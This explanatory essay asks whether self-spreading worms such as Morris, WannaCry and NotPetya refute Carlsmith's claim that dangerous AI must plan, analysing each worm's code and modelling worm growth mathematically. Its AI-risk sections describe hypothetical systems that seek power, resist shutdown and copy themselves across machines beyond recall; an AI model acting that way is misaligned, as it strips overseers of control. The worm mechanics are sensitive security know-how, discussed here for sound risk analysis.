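# Self-propagating computer worms and the claim that dangerous AI has to plan

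## Why do computer worms seem to count against the claim that dangerous AI has to plan?

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer without the attacker having to break into each one separately. The Morris worm of 1988 and the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya all followed rules that their creators had fixed before release. Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, which plausibly makes them the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever.

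One influential argument that advanced AI could permanently ruin humanity's prospects covers only AI systems that plan. The WannaCry worm seems to have planned nothing. If a program can do a billion dollars' worth of harm without planning, then planning looks like a poor test of which systems are dangerous. How serious this problem is depends on what the argument's proponents claim about planning and why they include it.

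### The argument from power-seeking

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two influential arguments for catastrophic risk from AI, one of which is that advanced systems are likely to seek power in pursuit of their goals. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out this argument in six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He supposes that by 2070 people will be able to build AI systems of a certain powerful kind, and that they will have strong incentives to do so. On his account, it will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. Some deployed systems will then seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage in total. Their power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and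 that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the probability of the whole sequence at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

The "certain kind" of system has three properties. It has advanced capability, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning. It also has strategic awareness, meaning that the models it plans with are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people. Such a system could predict about as well as a person how people would react if it resisted being switched off, and it would use that prediction in its plans.

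Carlsmith says he includes the planning condition to pick out the kind of goal-directed thinking that could lead a system to seek power. Money, computing resources and continued existence are useful for almost any objective, so a system that can work out the consequences of its actions can work out that it would do better with more of them, whatever its objective. This reasoning doesn't apply to a system that doesn't plan, because nothing in the system connects having more power with achieving its objective. He also says that this is one very specific worry, and that there are other ways to be worried about AI, even about existential catastrophe. A reader can still take from him a simple rule, the planning criterion: an AI system counts as dangerous only if it engages in agentic planning.

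### What counts as planning

Carlsmith defines agentic planning as making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. The model must link the system's possible actions to their outcomes, and the system must use it to select actions whose outcomes score well by its objectives. For example, someone who wants to travel from New York to San Francisco knows that a flight will get her there and that oversleeping will make her miss it, so she sets an alarm.

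People dispute whether human brains do anything like this, and Carlsmith does not try to settle the question. He counts a system as a planner if what goes on in it is close enough to the two-part procedure to justify predicting its behaviour as if it followed that procedure. So he does not require an explicitly represented objective function, or goals that are simple or long-term. The system may plan only sometimes, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it is planning.

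AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, meets Carlsmith's standard for planning. So do its successors AlphaZero and MuZero and, as far as he understands them, various self-driving cars. MuZero learns a model of a game in order to plan its moves. Thermostats, bottle caps, forest fires, balls rolling down hills and robots that twitch at random do not meet the standard. He leaves some cases open. AlphaStar plays the strategy game StarCraft with long, flexible manoeuvres, but it may or may not represent their distant consequences. GPT-3, a text-predicting model from 2020, might do something like planning as it writes, which its output alone might not reveal. Writing out a plan on request is not enough, because the system has to use the plan to promote its own objectives.

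The forest fire, which Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, is the example most like a worm. A fire tends to bring about one outcome, burnt forest, under a fair range of conditions, so it meets many proposed definitions of agency. It also spreads, as each burning tree ignites its neighbours. Yet people forecast fires from wind, slope and dry wood, without attributing beliefs to them.

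The fact that worms consist of if-then instructions doesn't show that they can't plan. Carlsmith considers the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot stove, which looks like a bare "if-then" in the nervous system and quite unlike planning a trip. He then points out that all complex thinking consists of many simpler steps, so a behaviour built out of if-thens may or may not resemble planning. That depends on whether the steps add up to a model and a choice made using it. Ordinary language is a bad guide here. Carlsmith prefers "planning" to "trying" partly because people readily say that a thermostat is trying to keep the house warm, but would hardly say that it is planning to. Security writers also describe worms loosely, as "trying" passwords and "looking for" victims.

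### Autonomy, replication and planning

Describing a worm without such talk takes a few terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that weakens its security. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is an update that removes the flaw. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it take different skills, as Halstead and Righetti point out. A vendor cannot patch a flaw that it doesn't know about. Even after it releases a patch, users take time to install it, and the exploit keeps working on every computer that doesn't have the patch. The payload is the part of a worm that does something other than spread, such as encrypting the victim's files.

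Some worms need a victim's help to spread. Many early ones arrived as email attachments, and when somebody opened the attachment, the program mailed itself to everyone in that person's address book. Other worms spread without help. The program picks a network address and sends its exploit there. If the computer at that address has the flaw the exploit targets, the program installs a copy of itself, which repeats the routine. Programmers write all of a fixed-logic worm's ways of spreading before release, and these do not change in response to what the worm encounters. Halstead and Righetti study only worms that cannot "agentically" change their own code after release. They also exclude polymorphic worms, such as Conficker, whose code does change. But a program can alter its code by a fixed recipe, so Conficker's changes are not in themselves evidence of planning.

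Halstead and Righetti define a worm as malware that can "autonomously propagate", which requires autonomy and replication but not planning. Autonomy means operating without a person directing each step. Replication means causing copies of oneself to be made, each of which can do the same. Planning means selecting actions by means of a model of their outcomes. A system can have one of these properties without the others. A thermostat runs for years without supervision but neither copies itself nor plans. AlphaGo plans its moves but does not replicate. A chain letter replicates, but it has essentially no autonomy because people have to copy it. A fixed-logic worm is autonomous and replicates, but it does not appear to plan, because its program contains no estimate of what would follow from infecting one computer rather than another.

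The phrase "autonomous AI" can describe a system that nobody supervises or one that pursues goals of its own, which encourages people to confuse the two. Anyone who concludes that a system must be directing itself because no one is directing it has assumed planning where there may be none. A worm spreads unsupervised without planning, so that conclusion needs an argument.

### What Carlsmith says about replicators

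Carlsmith did notice the case, though he gives it only a footnote. In the main text he compares power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and hard to keep from spreading, but which is not *trying* to spread or to avoid the clean-up. The footnote concedes that harmful structures optimized for self-replication are a closer analogy. He lists pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo", a name for hypothetical microscopic machines that turn whatever is around them into more of themselves. These too, he says, lack the relevant type of agency and intelligence. (Strictly, a computer virus attaches itself to other programs and a worm stands alone, but nothing in his remark turns on the difference.)

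Carlsmith thinks the lack of agency matters because AI systems that do not seek power may cause a lot of harm, but only as much as their existing power allows, and they will not try to keep that power when people move to stop them. He therefore sees much less reason to expect that people would let such a problem grow to an existential scale without noticing and correcting it. He gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. The town without electricity may suffer badly, but the system does not threaten the whole future, because it does not hack into more computers to improve its calculations or resist when engineers come to remove it.

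This containment claim assumes that the harm has a limit and that the system does not resist attempts to stop it. A defender of the counterexample will dispute the limit. The grid controller runs only one grid, whereas a worm starts on one computer and how far it spreads depends on how many others have the same flaw.

Elsewhere in the report, Carlsmith relies heavily on replication to explain why AI could be so dangerous. He writes that when a bridge fails or a plane crashes, the damage stays limited and passive, whereas an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory spreads quickly and becomes harder to contain as it goes. He thinks the virus is the better analogy for power-seeking AI. He warns that a system highly skilled at hacking into computers and copying itself could spread widely, and might be very difficult to eradicate once it was running on an unknown number of machines. In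 one scenario, humans cannot destroy all the copies without something as extreme as shutting down the internet. In each of the AI cases, the system that copies itself also plans and seeks power. The engineered virus does neither, yet Carlsmith asks his reader to imagine one with a significant chance of killing almost everyone on Earth.

### The counterexample in three strengths

No published work seems to set out the case from worms as a complete argument against the planning criterion. What follows is a reconstruction.

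1. Fixed-logic worms do not engage in agentic planning.
2. Some fixed-logic worms have done serious harm.
3. So a system can do serious harm without planning.
4. Some of these worms did harm around the world, and their makers could not recall them once the copies were loose.
5. So a system can do global harm that its makers cannot recall, without planning.
6. An AI system could replicate as these worms did, do far more harm, and still not plan; and the harm could grow until it destroyed humanity's long-term potential.
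7. So a system could cause an existential catastrophe without planning, and the planning criterion is false.

The weak version of the argument stops at step 3. It counts against using planning as a test for every kind of danger, as a regulator would do by screening AI systems for planning and approving any that don't plan. It does not contradict Carlsmith, who explicitly says that systems that never seek power may do a lot of harm.

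The middle version extends to step 5 and challenges the containment claim. Halstead and Righetti write that NotPetya, for example, did severe harm across the world even though its makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. In such cases, the makers' intentions and the power they meant the program to have are poor guides to how far the harm will spread. The program can escape its makers' control without resisting anyone, because each copy runs on someone else's computer, where they can't switch it off. Carlsmith could accept step 5 as it stands, since harm can be global and beyond its makers' control but still fall well short of the existential scale because other people contain it. The middle version is a problem for him only if containment fails for reasons that would still apply when the stakes were much higher.

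Only the strong version of the argument, which continues to step 7, denies the planning criterion for existential risk, and it depends almost entirely on step 6. No worm has come close to causing an existential catastrophe. Besides not planning, worms have nothing like advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense, so a real test of his criterion would be a program that surpasses the best human hackers and copies itself without planning. The history of worms doesn't show whether such a program is possible.

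Step 6 has some support in print. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES) (2020)* uses the word "prepotent" for AI whose expansion humanity could not contend with. This would include AI systems that could replicate themselves and consume the Earth's physical resources too quickly for civilization to intervene. That condition is about speed and scale and includes no requirement to plan, but it doesn't imply that a system could meet it without planning.

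*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence (2021)* goes further in one respect by locating existential danger in "peripheral systems", the weapons, machines and networks that a mind acts through, rather than in the mind itself. On its assumptions, grey goo and killer robots could come about without superintelligence. Its main example, however, is Stalin, who could kill a million people in two years because he had the Soviet security apparatus. Stalin planned, so the example shows only that a dangerous system need not be brilliant, which is less than step 6 requires.

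The same paper also lists, among possible catastrophes, the collapse of a civilization that can no longer function without internet-connected systems. It cites the 2017 attack on the shipping company Maersk, which was caused by the NotPetya worm. This is the closest any published work comes to describing a route from an actual worm to step 7. The paper calls the risk debatable because civilization got along satisfactorily in 1995 without depending on a global internet.

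## What did the Morris worm, WannaCry and NotPetya do, and was any of it planning?

The argument from worms starts from the premise that fixed-logic worms do not engage in agentic planning. Testing that premise requires checking each worm's code for the two parts of Carlsmith's definition, a model of outcomes and the use of that model to select actions. Researchers have taken apart all three worms and published their findings, so the test does not have to rely on outward behaviour alone.

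### The Morris worm

In the autumn of 1988 the Internet linked about 60,000 computers, whose users were mostly researchers in universities, companies and government. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, had found several ways to break into them. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, he wrote the worm to show how weak the network's security was. He released it on 2 November from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide that it came from Cornell.

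In *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), the computer scientist Eugene Spafford pieced together a chronology from colleagues' emails and other reports. Administrators found the worm at Stanford at about nine that evening. It reached Berkeley and Princeton by about half past ten, and the universities of Maryland and Utah, Dartmouth College and an Army research laboratory before midnight.

The worm could run only on Sun 3 workstations and VAX machines that used a version of UNIX derived from Berkeley's. It had several ways in. One was a testing feature in the mail program, which many vendors and administrators had left switched on, and which let the sender of a message run commands on the receiving computer. Another was a flaw in a small program that gave out information about a computer's users and did not check the length of a request before storing it. Users could also list other computers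 from which they could log in without a password, and a copy of the worm on one of those computers could get in the same way.

It also broke passwords. UNIX stored them scrambled in a file that any user could read, so a program could scramble a likely word and check it against the file without making a failed login. The worm tried each user's account name, forwards and backwards, then the user's own names, then a list of 432 words that it carried, and finally the computer's dictionary. Some sites told Spafford that it had broken more than half of their passwords. When it had a user's password, it searched that user's files for other computers where the same person had accounts, and used the password there too.

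Each copy of the Morris worm ran in a loop. It collected the names of other computers from configuration files and network tables, shuffled them, and attacked some of them, trying one method after another until one worked. It then spent a while guessing passwords before returning to the list. It also hid itself in some simple ways. It ran under the name of an ordinary command program, deleted its own files once it had loaded them into memory, and about every three minutes started a new process and ended the old one, so that no single process ran long enough to stand out.

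The Morris worm had no payload. It did not delete or alter anybody's data, and it did its damage by copying itself. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, compared three reverse-engineered versions of the code and concluded that the worm wrote files only to copy itself and sent nothing out of infected computers except further copies.

### The one-in-seven rule

Morris wanted the worm to go unnoticed. Several copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so he had each new copy check whether another was already running there. If so, one of the two was supposed to quit. But he foresaw that administrators could exploit this check by making their computers falsely report that a copy was already present, so he programmed the worm to stay regardless one time in seven.

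Descriptions of the exception differ in detail. According to the Second Circuit, the worm copied itself onto a machine every seventh time it received the answer "yes". Spafford, who worked from the code, writes that one copy in seven, chosen at random, never checked for others, and he calls these copies "immortal". Under either description, roughly one in seven copies arriving at an infected machine stayed there, so the number of copies grew in proportion to the number of arrivals.

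Morris expected few copies to reach each machine, and he relied on restarts to clear them before they piled up. A copy existed only in memory, so it disappeared when somebody shut the machine down, typically every week or two. But copies came constantly. One machine in the physics department at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts in seven and a half hours, all from computers at Cornell. If every attempt had succeeded, the one-in-seven exception alone would have left about 32 copies running.

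The check had faults of its own. Eichin and Rochlis, members of the MIT group that decompiled the program, list several in *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989). (They call it a virus, but Spafford notes in his 2003 paper *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that the security community has settled on "worm".) If several copies reached a clean machine within a few seconds of each other, each found no other copy answering yet and tried to become the one that answered. One succeeded. The rest gave up on the check and kept running, and no later check could remove them. A copy that lost the contest with another quit only after it had compiled its lists of computers and users, tried the obvious passwords on every account, and then tried ten more words on each.

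On a busy machine, the check between two copies could also time out, and then both stayed. The extra copies slowed the machine further, which made the check fail more often. Spafford thinks the one-in-seven exception was probably the main cause of the overload, whereas Eichin and Rochlis emphasize the faulty check. Nobody seems to have measured how much each contributed.

The mistake overloaded machines with extra copies of the worm, which made the infection obvious to administrators. A machine's load is roughly the number of programs waiting to run, and on the gateway machines that connected a campus to the network it was usually below 10 at night. At the University of Utah, the gateway's load rose to 100 within about an hour of the first infection. Princeton's main computer crashed at a load of 68. The extra copies also made the worm spread faster than Morris expected, because each copy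 shuffled its list of targets differently and so attacked different machines.

### Why Morris could not call it back

Morris soon realised that the worm was copying itself much faster than he had intended, but he had no way to stop it. Spafford found no mechanism in the code to halt the spread. The copies did not report to anyone either. The program included a routine to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley after about one infection in fifteen, but a programming error prevented it from sending anything. Only the owners of the infected computers could switch the copies off.

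So Morris could only warn others. He telephoned a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who at 3:34 on Thursday morning posted an anonymous message to a mailing list with three steps for blocking the worm. The message was delayed because the worm had overloaded the machines and network that carried it, and one computer on its route was out of service for most of the crisis. Eichin and Rochlis found that the copy sent to their project at MIT arrived just before six on Saturday morning, more than two days after Sudduth posted it. By then, programmers at Berkeley had already published repairs.

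Many sites made things worse for themselves by shutting down their mail programs when they learned that the worm came in by mail. This cut them off from instructions for removing it but left its other routes open. MIT and Berkeley never disconnected from the network, and programmers there could compare notes throughout.

Those programmers, and others at Purdue and elsewhere, ended the outbreak by capturing copies of the worm, taking them apart and circulating fixes. Programmers at Purdue found that an empty directory with the name the worm needed for its own file would protect a computer. The worm was gone from most sites within two days, and most machines were back on the network by the following Tuesday. Monitors continued to record infection attempts until early December, apparently from copies that nobody had cleaned up.

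### Where the figure of 6,000 machines came from

Accounts of the Morris worm usually say it infected about 6,000 computers. Eichin and Rochlis trace that number to a television interview. On the Thursday evening, two of the people in charge of MIT's computing told a Boston television crew that the Internet had 60,000 computers, a number from a presentation at an engineers' meeting the month before. They also estimated that the worm had infected a tenth of MIT's 2,000 computers, which was "a pure guess", although it seemed reasonable at the time. Some reporters explained that the total might be as high as 6,000 if the same share held everywhere. Others simply wrote that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

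The following June, the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, repeated the number in *Computer Security* (1989). The report's summary lists among its findings that the worm infected up to 6,000 computers, but the full text qualifies this with "reportedly".

Other contemporaries were more cautious. Seeley, in *A Tour of the Worm*, wrote only of "hundreds or thousands" of computers. Spafford put the share at less than 5% of the network, or fewer than 3,000 machines, and in the 2003 paper gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000, or 5% to 10%, based on "some estimates". The top of that range is exactly the MIT guess scaled up, so it probably isn't independent evidence. No one counted the infected machines while the worm was active, and counting them afterwards was hard because restarting a machine erased the worm's copies. The evidence supports only a rough figure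 of a few thousand.

### Did the Morris worm plan?

Some of what the Morris worm did looks like foresight. Before certain attacks, a copy tried to open an ordinary connection to the target and skipped the target if it refused. This check was meant to avoid wasting time on machines that didn't run UNIX, and it relied on Morris's prediction that a computer that refused the connection would probably resist the attacks too. The prediction was often wrong. Eichin and Rochlis give the example of a mail computer at MIT that accepted mail but not the test connection. The worm would skip such a machine even if it was vulnerable. The program couldn't discover or correct the error because it contained only the instruction to skip, not the prediction behind it.

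The Morris worm's disguises didn't involve planning either. It switched to a new process every three minutes whether or not anyone was looking, though such disguises would have been cunning in a human burglar.

The Morris worm kept copying itself onto machines that were already grinding to a halt, whereas a planner trying to spread without attracting attention would be expected to stop. This isn't decisive on its own, since a planner with a poor model of the world also makes mistakes. But programmers at MIT and Berkeley decompiled the worm completely, and the analyses describe no routine that measured how busy a machine was or predicted what its administrator would do about it. The worm slept between bouts of activity, which eased the load, but it did so on a schedule and not in response to the load.

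Morris did reason in this way. He considered what administrators might do, weighed the danger of false answers against the danger of too many copies, and settled on a ratio, but he badly misjudged how often new copies would arrive. The program contained none of this reasoning, only the number seven that resulted from it.

### WannaCry

WannaCry had a far better way into computers, and a destructive payload. As Halstead and Righetti recount, a group called the Shadow Brokers published a set of exploits in April 2017 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed. One of them, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Windows file sharing to let an attacker run a program on another machine over a network, without that machine's user doing anything. Microsoft had issued a patch on 14 March, a month before the leak, but many organisations had not installed it. For versions of Windows that it no longer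 supported, such as Windows XP, Microsoft offered no public patch until the worm was already spreading.

The worm appeared on Friday 12 May. Each copy contacted the addresses on its own local network and, at the same time, random addresses across the Internet. When a computer responded and had the flaw, the copy used EternalBlue to install itself there, and the new copy started doing the same. The payload then encrypted the user's files and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. By the end of the day WannaCry had hit hospitals in England, the Spanish telephone company Telefónica and many others.

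A kill switch stopped WannaCry, apparently by accident. Each copy first tried to reach a web address made of a long string of meaningless letters, and quit if it got an answer. No one owned the address, so at first no copy got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who was studying the worm, noticed the address that afternoon and registered it for about ten dollars, a routine way to see which infected computers are trying to make contact. From then on, new copies got an answer and quit without encrypting or spreading. Hutchins learned only afterwards that he had halted the attack. Halstead and Righetti put the time from the start of the attack to the kill switch at seven hours.

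The switch did not help people whose files the worm had already encrypted. It also failed inside some company networks, where copies of the worm could not reach the address directly and so kept running. The usual estimate is that WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in around 150 countries. In the first few days, Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported 200,000 victims, while the White House reported more than 300,000 infected machines, so the usual estimate is better treated as an order of magnitude than an exact count.

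WannaCry's kill switch complicates one premise of the argument from worms, that the makers of some worms could not recall them once they had spread. Anyone, including WannaCry's makers, could have stopped most new infections at any time by registering the kill switch's web address for a small fee. This would not have undone the encryption. The Morris worm fits the premise much better, because its author wanted to stop it and had no means to do so.

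The way WannaCry found its victims gives no reason to think it planned. It went through the local addresses and picked others at random, so it never selected one computer over another because of what would follow. The web address it checked is a more interesting case. Hutchins suggested that WannaCry's makers meant the check as a way to detect laboratories. Researchers often run suspect programs on an isolated computer that imitates the Internet and returns an answer for any address. A program that gets an answer from an address that shouldn't exist is probably under observation, and researchers will learn less about it if it does nothing.

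If Hutchins is right, whoever wrote the check reasoned about what researchers do and what they would learn, but the program did not. The program has a test and an instruction to quit. It has no representation of a laboratory or a researcher that could be true or false, so it couldn't take account of the change when the address began to answer everywhere, in hospitals and factories as well as in laboratories. We can tell that WannaCry wasn't planning because it goes straight from the answer to the exit, with no step where it could weigh anything. The fact that it quit isn't enough to show this, since a planner that wrongly believed it was in a laboratory would have quit too.

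### NotPetya

NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. It started in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used to file their taxes. The attackers had broken into the developer's computers and used the program's automatic updates to deliver the worm to customers. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over this and other attacks.

NotPetya used EternalBlue and a second exploit from the same leak. Microsoft's March patch protected against both, and many more organisations had installed it after WannaCry. But NotPetya could also spread to patched computers. It searched an infected computer's memory for the usernames and passwords of people who had logged in there, and used them to log in to other computers on the same network through Windows' remote management tools. These logins looked like an administrator's normal work. A company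 could patch nearly every machine and still lose its whole network if one unpatched machine held the password of someone with administrator rights over the rest.

NotPetya's payload encrypted files and then, within about an hour, restarted the computer and encrypted the index that Windows needs to find anything on the disk. It then displayed a ransom demand telling victims to send an identification code with their payment. Analysts soon found that the code was random, so the attackers could not use it to work out a decryption key. In practice, NotPetya destroyed data and only looked like ransomware.

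NotPetya's makers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine. They released it through software that had little use outside the country, and it spread only to computers that the infected machine could reach over its own networks, unlike WannaCry, which also contacted random addresses on the Internet. But the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck, the food company Mondelez and the French building-materials company Saint-Gobain all did business in Ukraine, and the worm travelled through their internal networks to offices and factories in other countries.

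Estimates of how many computers NotPetya infected vary widely. Microsoft, using reports from its own security software, counted fewer than 20,000 in the first days, more than 70% of them in Ukraine, with cases in about 65 countries. Figures from two victims alone add up to nearly 75,000 machines. Maersk's chairman said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and Mondelez claimed in a lawsuit against its insurer that it had lost 24,000 laptops and 1,700 servers. Microsoft's count missed computers that didn't run its security software and those that NotPetya disabled before they could report. The companies' figures may include machines that staff reinstalled as a precaution. The total was probably well above Microsoft's figure, but nobody has established an upper limit.

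NotPetya had no kill switch on the Internet, but it died out quickly because each copy disabled the computer it was running on, usually within the hour, and could not cross to an unconnected network. Researchers discovered that a copy would quit if it found a file with a particular name in the Windows folder, evidently a marker to prevent it from running twice on the same machine. Administrators could protect a computer by creating the file, much as Purdue's programmers had done with an empty directory in 1988. But they had to do this on each machine separately, whereas registering WannaCry's address had protected computers all over the world at once. In early July the Ukrainian police seized the accounting company's servers, closing the route by which the worm had entered.

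### The hard case: passwords found along the way

NotPetya is the hardest of the three to classify because what it could do depended on what it found. Its makers could not have known before release which passwords it would collect or which computers those would open. An ordinary employee's password might get it no further, while the password of a network administrator who had logged in to the infected machine might open every computer in the company. To someone watching the network, collecting a password on one machine and using it on another would have looked a good deal like finding means to an end.

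It also adjusted to its surroundings in smaller ways, such as skipping some of its steps when it detected certain antivirus products. Such adjustments are simple if-then rules, but Carlsmith's hot-stove example showed that this alone doesn't rule out a plan.

NotPetya represented its surroundings by keeping a list of computers it could reach and a list of usernames and passwords. A model in Carlsmith's sense would also have to cover what would happen if the worm used a certain password now, used it later, or didn't use it. NotPetya's lists didn't include this information.

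NotPetya does seem to have carried some knowledge of consequences. Using one computer's passwords on another works only because people and companies reuse them, and a program that exploits this fact must in some sense embody it. That knowledge came from the programmers, but a planner can get its model from its designers too. DeepMind's programmers gave AlphaGo the rules of Go, and it still plans, because it uses what it has to compare one move with another. NotPetya had no options to compare, since it applied every password it found to every computer within reach.

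The second part of the definition, selection by objective, is easier to test, because one can ask what a planner would have done differently. Analysts found no step in NotPetya that ranked computers by importance, so it handled the server that held a company's backups like any other computer. Even if a copy had found an administrator's password and still had hundreds of computers to infect, the restart ended its work within the hour, as it did for every other copy. A planner seeking the greatest possible destruction would have kept that copy running longer, and one seeking to damage only Ukraine would have stopped at the Ukrainian office. NotPetya did neither, so treating it as a planner with either objective gives wrong predictions. An engineer who knew the worm's rules and which passwords were on which machines could have predicted its course without assuming it had an aim.

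NotPetya's use of stolen passwords to spread was not new. In 1988 the Morris worm cracked passwords on one machine and used them on others, and it too followed a fixed sequence. If reusing passwords made NotPetya a planner, the Morris worm would be one too, and so would many ordinary programs that log in with saved passwords. The premise that these worms did not plan therefore holds even for NotPetya, the hardest case of the three. NotPetya is still closer to planning than WannaCry, because a worm that scored each password by what it would open and saved the best for the right moment would be only a modest extension of NotPetya and would at least begin to plan.

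### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, is another borderline case because it contained a detailed description of its target. It spread on USB sticks and over local networks, and on each computer it checked for Siemens software that controls industrial machinery. It delivered its payload only where the equipment matched the stored description, which fits the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. There it changed the speed of the centrifuges while it played recordings of normal readings back to the operators. It had reached roughly 100,000 computers by the autumn of 2010, including those in Iran, and on those without matching equipment it copied itself but otherwise lay dormant. These checks make Stuxnet look far more selective than NotPetya, but it only compared equipment with a stored pattern and had no estimate of what sabotage would achieve.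 The false readings come closest to a model of other people's minds, since they worked by keeping the operators calm, but Stuxnet would have played them even if nobody had been in the control room.

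## How fast can a program with fixed rules spread?

Outside its victims' local networks, WannaCry found new computers by guessing addresses. This method spreads a worm quickly because every infected computer starts guessing too. The speed depends only on how many addresses exist, how many of them lead to computers with the flaw the worm exploits, and how many guesses each infected computer makes per second.

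### The growth equation

The Internet addresses that these worms probed are 32-bit numbers, so there are 2^32 of them, or about 4.3 billion. Suppose that N of them lead to vulnerable computers, and that each infected computer sends the exploit to s random addresses per second. Each of these probes has a chance of N ÷ 2^32 of hitting a vulnerable computer. One infected computer therefore finds K vulnerable computers per second, where

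K = s × N ÷ 2^32.

Let a be the share of the N vulnerable computers that the worm has infected so far. There are then aN infected computers, each making K hits per second, but only a fraction 1 − a of those hits land on a computer that doesn't yet have a copy. Dividing the number of new infections per second by N gives

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a).

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, applied this equation to worms. It is the logistic equation, which epidemiologists had long used for diseases. Its solution is

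a = e^(K(t−T)) ÷ (1 + e^(K(t−T))),

where T is the moment when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable computers.

The ratio of infected to uninfected computers therefore doubles every ln 2 ÷ K, or about 0.69 ÷ K, throughout the outbreak. Early on, nearly all the vulnerable computers are uninfected, so the number of infected ones doubles in the same time. In a population of 75,000, a worm needs about 16 of these doubling times to get from one computer to half of them, and about three more to get from half to 90%. Growth slows because more of the vulnerable computers the worm finds already have a copy, reaching nine in ten when 90% are infected.

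The equation assumes that N stays fixed, so nobody patches or switches off a computer during the outbreak. It also assumes that all infected computers probe at the same rate, that they can all reach each other, and that they stay infected.

If the number of vulnerable computers, N, is twice as large, a worm can infect twice as many and its infections double in half the time. Staniford and colleagues therefore expected worm authors to look for flaws in the most widely used programs. Guessing addresses at random is slow when vulnerable computers are scarce. In 1988, with 6,000 vulnerable computers and ten probes a second from each infected one, a worm that guessed at random would have taken about 14 hours to double its infections, so the Morris worm had to collect addresses from the computers it infected.

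### SQL Slammer

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software, for which Microsoft had released a patch the previous year. Moore, Paxson, Savage and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, counted about 75,000 infected computers and estimated that each one sent about 4,000 probes a second early in the outbreak. With these inputs,

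K = 4,000 × 75,000 ÷ 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.07 per second.

Each infected computer would find another about every 14 seconds, and the number of infected computers would double about every 10 seconds (0.69 ÷ 0.07).

The measured growth was faster than in the worked example. The article fits the equation to probes recorded by DShield, a project that collects reports of intrusion attempts from many networks, and gets K = 6.7 per minute, or 0.11 per second. At that rate, the doubling time is about 6 seconds. Unless the fit is wrong, the inputs to the worked example must together be off by a factor of about 1.6.

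The number of computers is the least certain input. The researchers recorded 74,856 distinct addresses in the first 30 minutes and treat this as a lower bound. Slammer's author made mistakes in the code that generated random addresses, so each copy cycled through a list much shorter than the whole Internet, and many copies never probed an address that the researchers were monitoring. Either a vulnerable population of about 120,000 or an average of 6,400 probes a second would close the gap on its own. The higher probe rate is possible, since the fastest computer they observed sent 26,000 a second.

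The third input, 2^32, is still valid despite the faulty generator. Each copy started its cycle at a point that depended on how long its computer had been running, so across thousands of copies every address was about equally likely to receive a probe. The fit is less certain because the researchers considered most of their data too coarse for such short intervals.

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, a preliminary report by the same team (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), put K at 7 per minute, give or take 1, which again gives a doubling time of about 6 seconds. The report states the doubling time as 8.5 seconds, but that is 1 ÷ K, the time in which the number of infected computers grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Both publications seem to make the same mistake with an earlier worm, Code Red. They give its doubling time as 37 minutes, but its measured K of 1.6 per hour gives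 26 minutes.

Slammer's probing levelled off after about three minutes, far below the rate the equation predicts, because the worm had filled the network links it was using and some networks had failed under the load. Its copies were sending about 55 million probes a second, whereas 75,000 computers probing at the early rate would have sent 300 million. The worm still infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Many administrators began to block its traffic within the hour, but by then almost all the vulnerable computers were infected.

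### Code Red and the counting of victims

Researchers can't inspect every computer on the Internet during an outbreak, so they monitor a block of addresses that almost no computers use, called a network telescope. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so traffic to them is mostly attacks, errors or the effects of attacks elsewhere. If a worm picks addresses at random, a telescope covering 1/256 of Internet addresses receives about one in 256 of its probes.

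Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, used a network telescope and two smaller networks to measure a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. The first version of Code Red barely spread because its random-number generator started from the same value in every copy, so all the copies probed the same addresses in the same order. On 19 July a version appeared that started from a different value each time, and it infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. It stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to start attacking the White House website then.

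The researchers counted an address as infected if it sent at least two probes to nonexistent computers in the networks they monitored, and they fitted K at 1.6 per hour. Staniford and colleagues got 1.8 per hour from the number of probes arriving at another site, the Chemical Abstracts Service. They preferred to count probes because the number of probes is proportional to the number of computers infected at that moment, whereas each infected computer takes a while to probe any particular site for the first time.

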